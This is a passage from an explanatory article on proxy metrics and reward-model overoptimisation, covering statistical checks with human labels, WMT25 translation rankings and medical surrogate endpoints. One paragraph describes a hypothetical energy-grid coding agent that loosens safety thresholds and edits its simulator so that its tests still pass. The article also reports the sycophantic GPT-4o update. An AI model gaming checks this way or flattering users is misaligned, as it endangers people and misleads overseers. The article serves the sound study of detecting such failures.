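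| Gradient regularisation | One extra gradient calculation per step | Does not avoid broad regions where the proxy is wrong |
| Early stopping | Measurements of the target metric, a detector or a limit on the proxy's error | Gives up gains if it stops too soon |
| Ensemble of reward models | Several models, preferably pretrained separately | All the members may share an error |
| Fresh labels | More human judgements during training | Costly and slow, and repeats the raters' own mistakes |

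A sensible minimum for a reward model or judge model is a KL penalty and regular measurements of the target metric. The penalty slows the policy's approach to the target metric's peak, and the measurements show when the policy has passed it. If the peak comes too early to be useful, fresh labels are the most likely way to delay it.

### Whether strong optimisation ends in catastrophe

So far, optimising a proxy too hard has led to worse answers. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, argue that if a sufficiently capable AI system acting in the world did this, the result would be a disaster. Their argument concerns objectives that score only outcomes, regardless of how the system brings them about.

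A system that acts at random is useless but mostly harmless. A robot with an untrained controller, for example, just falls over. A highly capable system that pursues a random goal is dangerous, because it would rearrange the world to suit that goal, and very few arrangements are good for people. A proxy has to contain enough information about what people want to keep a capable system from pursuing such a goal.

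Their example is a coding agent that manages software for an energy grid. Its objective counts power outages and checks whether the code passes periodic simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety thresholds that trigger them. It then edits the simulator so that the tests still pass. Both numbers look excellent, but the grid is now at risk of a catastrophic blackout. Engineers could rule out this trick, but they couldn't rule out every other one in advance.

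The central theorem gives a minimum for the information that the proxy must contain about the true reward:

(1/p) × KL(V ‖ v).

Here V is the lowest acceptable average reward, on a scale where 1 is best, and v is a slightly raised estimate of the reward a capable system would get by pursuing a random goal. The KL term compares two coins that land heads with probabilities V and v. The last quantity, p, is the highest chance that a capable system could bring about any one outcome if it tried, averaged over the environments it might face.

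With V = 0.5 and v = 0.01, the KL term is 2.3 bits. Making v a hundred times smaller raises it only to 5.6, so nearly all of the difficulty comes from p. If p is one in a billion, the proxy needs at least 2.3 billion bits. A choice between two answers provides at most one bit. If each choice takes 3 minutes, 58,000 people would need a year to make that many.

The number is so large because the theorem assumes that knowing the value of one outcome reveals nothing about any other. The proxy then needs a separate list of good outcomes for every situation the system might face. Real preferences violate the theorem's assumption, and reward models are useful because judgements on some answers help predict judgements on others.

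Marklund and colleagues extend the theorem to outcomes that fall into groups with equal value. They argue that the requirement stays about as large, because similar outcomes tend to be achievable or unachievable together. That holds for narrow groups, such as two nearly identical histories of the same grid, but is doubtful for broad ones. If one group contained every future in which the power stays on and nobody tampers with the simulator, a capable system could almost certainly reach some member of it. Then p would be close to 1, and the minimum would fall to 2.3 bits. The theorem gives only a lower limit, so a few bits might still not be enough, but there would no longer be a case for an impossibly large requirement. Much of the argument depends on whether human values divide the future into broad, learnable categories or into countless small ones.

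The theorem also assumes that the developer fixes the objective before the system learns about its environment, and that the system then finds the best possible policy for that objective. Marklund and colleagues acknowledge that developers today stop training long before that point and can correct a proxy when they notice a problem. They also prove that limited optimisation of a well-chosen proxy can beat doing nothing useful, however little information the proxy contains. This matches Gao and colleagues' curves, which rise before they fall, but the theorem does not show how much optimisation is safe.

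In Aouad and colleagues' model, by contrast, gains level off and never turn into disaster. The two models differ mainly because they make different assumptions about outcomes that the proxy gives no information about. Aouad and colleagues assume that an unlabelled answer is, on average, as good as the starting policy's answers. Marklund and colleagues assume that an arbitrary outcome is far worse than leaving things alone. The first assumption is reasonable for best-of-n with a chatbot, which only returns answers the original model might have written. The second is more plausible for an agent that can take many actions in the world and has trained far beyond its starting point. Developers therefore have more reason to optimise lightly and keep updating the objective when training agents with wide powers than when ranking a chatbot's answers. Marklund and colleagues leave open whether continual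 updating would be enough to avert catastrophe, and whether a system can be dangerous after training has stopped.

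## Checking the result against the target metric

Regularly measuring the target metric shows when optimisation has gone too far, and it requires far fewer judgements than training does. The hypothetical training run used 1.6 million human judgements, while checking whether the trained model is better than the old one may take fewer than a thousand.

### How many comparisons a check needs

Suppose raters compare answers from a new model and an old one, with a different prompt each time. If the models are equally good, the new one should win about 50% of the comparisons. The standard error of the win rate, the typical size of its chance variation, is 0.5/√n for n comparisons. By convention, a win rate more than 1.96 standard errors from 50% is significant at the 5% level. Chance alone produces such a result one time in 20.

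Now suppose the new model really wins 55% of the time. The standard error is then √(0.55 × 0.45/n), or about 0.497/√n. The developer wants an 80% chance of getting a significant result, which statisticians call 80% power. A bell curve has 80% of its area above the point 0.84 standard errors below its centre, so that point must coincide with the threshold for significance:

0.50 + 1.96 × 0.5/√n = 0.55 − 0.84 × 0.497/√n.

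This gives √n = (0.98 + 0.42)/0.05 = 28, so the check takes about 780 comparisons. To pass, the new model has to win about 53.5% of them.

| True win rate | Comparisons needed | Cost at 3 minutes each and Prolific's rate | Cost at GDPval's $86 each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 19,600 | $17,000 | $1.7 million |
| 52% | 4,900 | $4,200 | $420,000 |
| 55% | 780 | $670 | $67,000 |
| 60% | 190 | $170 | $17,000 |
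| 70% | 47 | $40 | $4,000 |

Halving the lead that a check has to detect roughly quadruples its cost. Developers should therefore decide beforehand what the smallest worthwhile improvement is.

Raters' mistakes pull the win rate towards 50%. The agreement among GDPval's experts suggests that each rater is right only 82% of the time. If a perfect judge would choose the new model 55% of the time, such raters would choose it about 53.2% of the time. Detecting a 53.2% win rate takes about 1,900 comparisons. Asking ten raters about each of 78 prompts would also produce 780 judgements, but they would contain less information than judgements on 780 different prompts, because the new model might happen to do well on those 78.

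Checking many versions also makes a false positive more likely. If a developer tests ten versions that are all exactly as good as the old model, each on fresh comparisons, there is a 22% chance that at least one will look significantly better. The developer can avoid this by choosing a version with one set of judgements and then testing only that version on a new set.

### Combining a few human labels with many proxy scores

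Judge models can score thousands of outputs for a few dollars, and their scores are often consistent. *Hy-MT3* (2026), a report on translation models by Tencent's Hunyuan team, compared a judge with ten professional annotators on 651 translations, each scored from 0 to 100. The annotators' scores for the same translation had an average standard deviation of 15.6 points. When the judge scored each translation ten times, the average standard deviation was 3.3 points.

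But consistent scores can still be biased, and averaging more of them doesn't remove the bias. In *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?*, Gao, Sicilia and Shi (2026) used a judge called GEMBA to estimate the difference in quality between pairs of translation systems, with a 95% confidence interval for each estimate. Only about 30% of the intervals contained the true difference, rather than the expected 95%.

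Their remedy is prediction-powered inference, a statistical method from 2023 that uses a small sample of human scores to correct a large number of proxy scores. Suppose a judge model gives 10,000 of a new model's answers an average of 7.4 points. For another 200 answers, the average is 6.6 from people and 7.5 from the judge. The judge scores these 0.9 points too high on average, so the corrected estimate is 7.4 − 0.9 = 6.5.

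In general, the estimate is

Y − λ(g_L − g_U),

where Y is the average human score, g_L is the average proxy score on the outputs that people judged, g_U is the average proxy score on the rest, and λ sets how much weight the proxy gets. In the example, λ is 1. The judge's scores suggest that the 200 answers were slightly better than usual, by 0.1 points, so the formula lowers the human average by that amount. If the judge added three points to every score, both g_L and g_U would rise by three and the estimate would stay the same.

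With L human labels, U other outputs and the best choice of λ, the variance of the estimate (the square of its standard error) is

(σ²/L) × [1 − ρ²U/(L + U)],

where σ is the standard deviation of the human scores and ρ is the correlation between human and proxy scores. When U is much larger than L, the part in square brackets is close to 1 − ρ². A correlation of 0.8 therefore cuts the variance by 64%, so 36 labels give the same precision as 100 would without the proxy. If people label 200 outputs and the judge scores only 800 more, the variance falls by 51%.

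The correlation has to hold for individual outputs, or for differences between individual outputs when comparing two systems. A judge can estimate the average success rates of 24 phone agents almost perfectly and still be unreliable on single runs. A correlation of 0.8 is also high for a choice between two answers. If each side wins half the time and there are no ties, the proxy has to agree with a person 90% of the time to reach it. GDPval's automated grader agreed with experts 66% of the time, which would give a correlation of 0.32 and save about 10%. Experts agreed with each other 71% of the time, and a proxy that matched them at that rate would still save only 18%.

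Gao, Sicilia and Shi tested the method on six sets of translations for which people had scored every output. They hid all but 20 to 200 of the human scores and added 800 outputs with only a proxy score. Intervals from the combined method contained the true difference close to 95% of the time and were narrower than intervals from the human scores alone. Using different source texts for each system, instead of the same ones, increased the variance of the combined estimate by 11% to 167% on average, depending on the data set.

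With few labels, the usual significance test can give too many false positives because the developer has to estimate both λ and the variance from the same small sample. In such cases, the researchers recommend a permutation test, which randomly swaps which system counts as the first and checks how often the resulting difference is at least as large as the observed one.

### Why the labels must come from the optimised system

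The correction is valid only if the labelled outputs are a random sample of the outputs being assessed. Labels collected before the optimisation do not meet this condition. Suppose people rated the starting model's answers 7.0 on average and the judge rated them 7.2. A developer who used that gap of 0.2 for the correction would estimate the new model's quality as 7.2, whereas the estimate from fresh labels is 6.5.

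Optimisation tends to widen the gap between the proxy and the target metric, because it favours outputs that the proxy scores too highly. It can also weaken the correlation between the two, which is what reduces the number of labels needed. For instance, ROUGE's agreement with people fell to chance level on summaries from models trained with human feedback. A developer comparing a new model with an old one therefore needs labels for the new model's outputs, even if thousands already exist for the old model's.

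Labelling only the outputs that look doubtful breaks the rule too, unless the developer corrects for the selection.

### A translation contest with two rankings

Machine translation is an unusually good place to test proxies because the Conference on Machine Translation (WMT) ranks many systems both automatically and by human judgement. In the 2025 contest (WMT25), the organisers evaluated 60 systems, and people judged a selection of them in 16 language pairs.

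*Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues, 2025) ranks systems automatically, for most languages by combining five scores. Two came from language models acting as judges, GPT-4.1 and Command A, and three from MetricX, XCOMET and CometKiwi, which are neural networks trained on people's ratings of translations. The organisers warned that some systems had been trained on these metrics or had used them to choose their outputs, so their scores might be inflated.

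Shy-hunyuan-MT, Tencent's 7-billion-parameter system, came first in all but one language pair. Zheng, Li and colleagues (2025) report in *Shy-hunyuan-MT at WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* that they trained it with GRPO. The reward was 20% BLEU, 40% XCOMET and 40% a score from the language model DeepSeek-V3, so most of it closely resembled the scoring behind the ranking. They described the high scores from the two judges as a sign of translations "that align well with human preferences".

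The human results were less favourable. In *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025), bilingual annotators marked the errors in each passage and then scored it from 0 to 100, except in two language pairs, which used a more detailed method based only on errors. Each system received roughly 330 to 450 judgements per language pair, and each judgement took 23 to 101 seconds on average. That is 2.5 to 12 hours of work per system for each language pair, which is practical for a check.

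The table covers the six language pairs in which Shy-hunyuan-MT ranked first under automatic scoring. Where a range of ranks is given, the differences between the systems in that range could be due to chance. The rankings include a professional human translation as a competitor, except in Italian.

| English into | Shy-hunyuan-MT's human score | Best machine's human score | Shy-hunyuan-MT's place |
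|---|---|---|---|
| Egyptian Arabic | 3.2 | 77.0 | 11–16 |
| Japanese | 79.9 | 85.8 | 8–12 |
| Estonian | 70.3 | 78.8 | 5–6 |
| Icelandic | 63.2 | 77.6 | 5 |
| Czech | 87.1 | 88.7 | 2 |
| Italian | 78.7 | 79.4 | 1–4 |

Shy-hunyuan-MT was still a good system in most languages. Among models with open weights and at most 20 billion parameters, it ranked in the top group for ten language pairs. The proxy's error varied so much between languages that no fixed reduction in the automatic scores would have corrected it.

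In Egyptian Arabic, the four systems with the best automatic ranks all had human scores below 4. The organisers note that systems tended to write Modern Standard Arabic, the formal written language, instead of the Egyptian dialect. Metrics such as CometKiwi don't receive the name of the target language, so they are likely to miss this mistake.

The automatic scores showed a warning sign before anyone collected human judgements. In both Czech and Egyptian Arabic, all three learned metrics rated Shy-hunyuan-MT above Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, but both language-model judges rated Gemini higher, as people later did. In Arabic, the GPT-4.1 judge gave Gemini 84.5 and Shy-hunyuan-MT 75.0. The language-model judges ranked the two systems correctly but scored Shy-hunyuan-MT far too high, so only human scores could show the size of the problem.

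The following year, WMT (2026) announced that WMT26 would drop the preliminary automatic ranking and that people would evaluate nearly all systems, including those with low automatic scores. According to *Hy-MT3*, the largest version of XCOMET then scored 0.82 on a measure of how well a metric's comparisons of systems match people's. The best language-model judges scored about 0.92, and even chrF, a simple count of shared letter sequences, scored 0.89. Training on XCOMET may have made it less reliable, but the WMT26 languages and texts were also different, and we can't separate the two causes from these figures.

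### Why a related metric is a poor check

A developer who has optimised one metric might try to avoid bias by checking the result with another. Kovacs, Deutsch and Freitag (2024) tested this in *Mitigating Metric Bias in Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*. They had Gemini 1.0 Pro write 128 translations of each text and kept the one that scored best on a chosen metric. For metrics that need no reference translation, this is ordinary best-of-n. For metrics that do need one, they averaged each candidate's scores against all the other candidates. The baseline was greedy decoding, in which the model always writes the most probable next word.

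These are average automatic scores over 14 language pairs. For MetricX, lower is better.

| Selection method | MetricX | XCOMET-XXL | CometKiwi-XXL | chrF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 1.58 | 82.3 | 76.8 | 57.2 |
| Best on MetricX | 0.66 | 85.5 | 79.0 | 50.3 |
| Best on MetricX-QE | 0.90 | 84.4 | 78.3 | 49.3 |
| Best on XCOMET-XXL | 1.25 | 89.9 | 80.8 | 50.4 |

Each learned metric improved most when the researchers selected for it, but the other learned metrics improved too. A developer who selected with MetricX and checked with XCOMET would have seen a clear gain.

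For the human test, the researchers sampled 400 texts in each of six language pairs. The same rater marked the errors in every version of a given text, so differences in strictness between raters could not favour one method. Selecting with a single metric did not generally beat greedy decoding. It was significantly worse in some cases, including Chinese–English translation with MetricX, even though it scored higher on other learned metrics.

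The selected translations were often fluent but inaccurate. In one Chinese text, a seller has not yet shipped an item but can do so in the afternoon. In the translation that scored best on both MetricX and XCOMET, the seller is out of stock. The rater gave this translation ten penalty points for inaccuracy, and two other metrics, CometKiwi and COMET22, scored it below the greedy translation.

That kind of disagreement makes an ensemble useful. The researchers ranked the 128 candidates separately on several metrics, including simple counts of matching words, and kept the candidate with the best average rank. People rated these translations significantly better than greedy ones overall (p < 0.001), and the ensemble came first in five of the six language pairs. On Chinese manuals, greedy decoding averaged 1.70 penalty points, selection with MetricX 2.60 and the ensemble 1.58. But on German news,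 the ensemble did slightly worse than greedy decoding, with 2.16 points against 1.95.

Earlier studies found that selecting translations with one metric did improve human ratings. Kovacs and colleagues suggest that older translation models had more room to improve in fluency, and that these gains made up for the lost accuracy. They used only one rater per translation, so individual figures are uncertain.

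An ensemble can still fail as a check. WMT25's automatic ranking averaged five metrics, and a system trained on close relatives of those metrics came first. The best independent check is one whose errors have a different cause. For example, if chrF drops by seven points while every learned metric improves, a developer should ask people to judge the translations before claiming progress. The drop alone doesn't prove that the translations are worse, since a good translation may use different words from the reference.

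### The update that passed its tests

The sycophantic GPT-4o update shows that checks involving people can also miss a failure. OpenAI released the update on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it on 28 April. On 2 May, it published an explanation of how the model had passed its review.

The expert testers who thought the model felt off were concerned about its changed tone and style. They did not explicitly identify sycophancy as the problem, and none of OpenAI's release tests measured it. OpenAI relied on the good results from benchmarks and A/B tests over the testers' concerns, and later called this the wrong decision.

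The A/B tests measured whether users liked the model's answers, and people often like agreement and praise. The tests could not show whether those answers were good for the users. The testers' unease was closer to the real target, but it was too vague to weigh against a percentage.

A developer can measure whether such unease is justified. If testers suspect that a new model agrees too readily with bad plans, for example, the developer could write prompts in which users describe such plans, and have people count how often the old and new models endorse them. Detecting a rise from 10% to 20%, again with 5% significance and 80% power, takes about 200 prompts for each model, and raters could judge the responses in a few days.

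OpenAI said afterwards that it would add sycophancy tests to its release process. It also said that concerns about a model's behaviour could now block a release even when A/B tests looked good.

### When the real outcome takes years

Medical researchers have long worked with target metrics that are slow to measure. To find out sooner whether a treatment works, they often use a surrogate endpoint, an early measurement that stands in for the outcome patients care about. Blood pressure, for example, can stand in for strokes.

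Patients with a good surrogate score usually do better, but that isn't enough to justify using it. In 1989 the statistician Ross Prentice proposed a stricter test. The surrogate has to predict the outcome, and it also has to capture the treatment's whole effect on that outcome. Once researchers know a patient's surrogate result, learning which treatment the patient received should tell them nothing more about the patient's prospects. In symbols,

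P(T | S, Z) = P(T | S),

where T is the true outcome, S is the surrogate and Z is the treatment.

In an invented example, 4% of patients with few irregular heartbeats die within a year, compared with 10% of those with many. A drug raises the share of patients with few irregular heartbeats from 20% to 80%. In the last column, the drug also damages the heart in another way, which adds six percentage points to every patient's risk of death.

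| | Patients with few irregular heartbeats | Deaths if the drug acts only on heartbeats | Deaths if it also does other damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Placebo | 20% | 8.8% | 8.8% |
| Drug | 80% | 5.2% | 11.2% |

The surrogate improves equally in both cases, but it fails Prentice's test in the second because patients with few irregular heartbeats have a 10% risk of death on the drug and a 4% risk without it.

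Something similar happened in the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST). Heart attack survivors who have frequent irregular heartbeats are more likely to die suddenly, so doctors had been prescribing drugs to suppress the irregular heartbeats. CAST tested whether this saved lives. The researchers first gave each patient a drug, and they randomly assigned only the patients whose irregular heartbeats it suppressed, so the treatment had already succeeded on the surrogate metric before the random assignment.

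In 1991 Echt and colleagues reported the results for two of the drugs, encainide and flecainide, in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. After an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients on one of the drugs had died (8.3%), compared with 26 of the 743 on a placebo (3.5%). The researchers had stopped this part of the trial early, in 1989. The drugs probably caused the extra deaths by triggering fatal heart rhythms.

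Prentice's test is hard to pass. It is also hard to apply, because it requires a trial that measures the true outcome. A surrogate that works for one drug can also fail for another that affects the body differently. This problem is worse in machine learning, because each round of optimisation is in effect a new drug, and the search tends to find whatever raises the surrogate, including changes that do harm.

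Developers who have some human scores can group outputs by proxy score and compare the old and new models' human scores within each group. If, among answers with a judge score of 8, people give the old model's answers an average of 7.6 and the new model's 6.4, the proxy fails to measure something that optimisation changed. With few human scores, though, finding no difference is weak evidence that none exists.

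When outcomes take years to appear, the developer of a medical system could keep a randomly chosen group of patients on the previous version, where that is ethical, and follow both groups after release. The developer can then use the early sign for day-to-day decisions and the long-term results to check whether the early sign is a good enough guide.

### Signs that a proxy has failed

Reading outputs is the check that takes the least effort. If a flaw affects 5% of a model's answers, someone who reads 50 random answers has a 92% chance of seeing it at least once. The highest-scoring answers are also worth reading, because they are more likely to contain exploits. Readers can miss a flaw that is in front of them, so they should know the subject and should not see the scores first.

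The remedy depends on the sign.

| Sign | What to do |
|---|---|
| The proxy score keeps rising while human scores level off or fall, as in the overoptimisation curves | Go back to the version with the best human score, and collect labels on recent outputs before training further |
| The trained metric and its relatives improve, but unrelated metrics get worse | Have people compare the old and new versions before claiming a gain |
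| The proxy agrees with people less often on new outputs than on old ones | Retrain the reward model or revise the rubric, using labels from the current policy |
| Top-scoring outputs share an oddity, such as broken sentences in summaries trained on ROUGE | Test whether the oddity alone raises the score, then correct the proxy |
| A judge gives credit for success that the record doesn't support | Check the result itself, for example with a program, instead of the model's account of it |
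| The average improves, but one language or group of users does much worse | Measure each group separately, and hold back the release for the groups that lose |
| Experts are uneasy although the numbers look good | Delay the release until a test of their specific worry has a result |
| People rate the new model's outputs lower than the old model's at the same proxy score | Stop using the proxy to compare the two models, and find out what it misses |
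| An early sign improves, but nobody has measured the final outcome | Release to a limited group, keep a comparison group and follow both |
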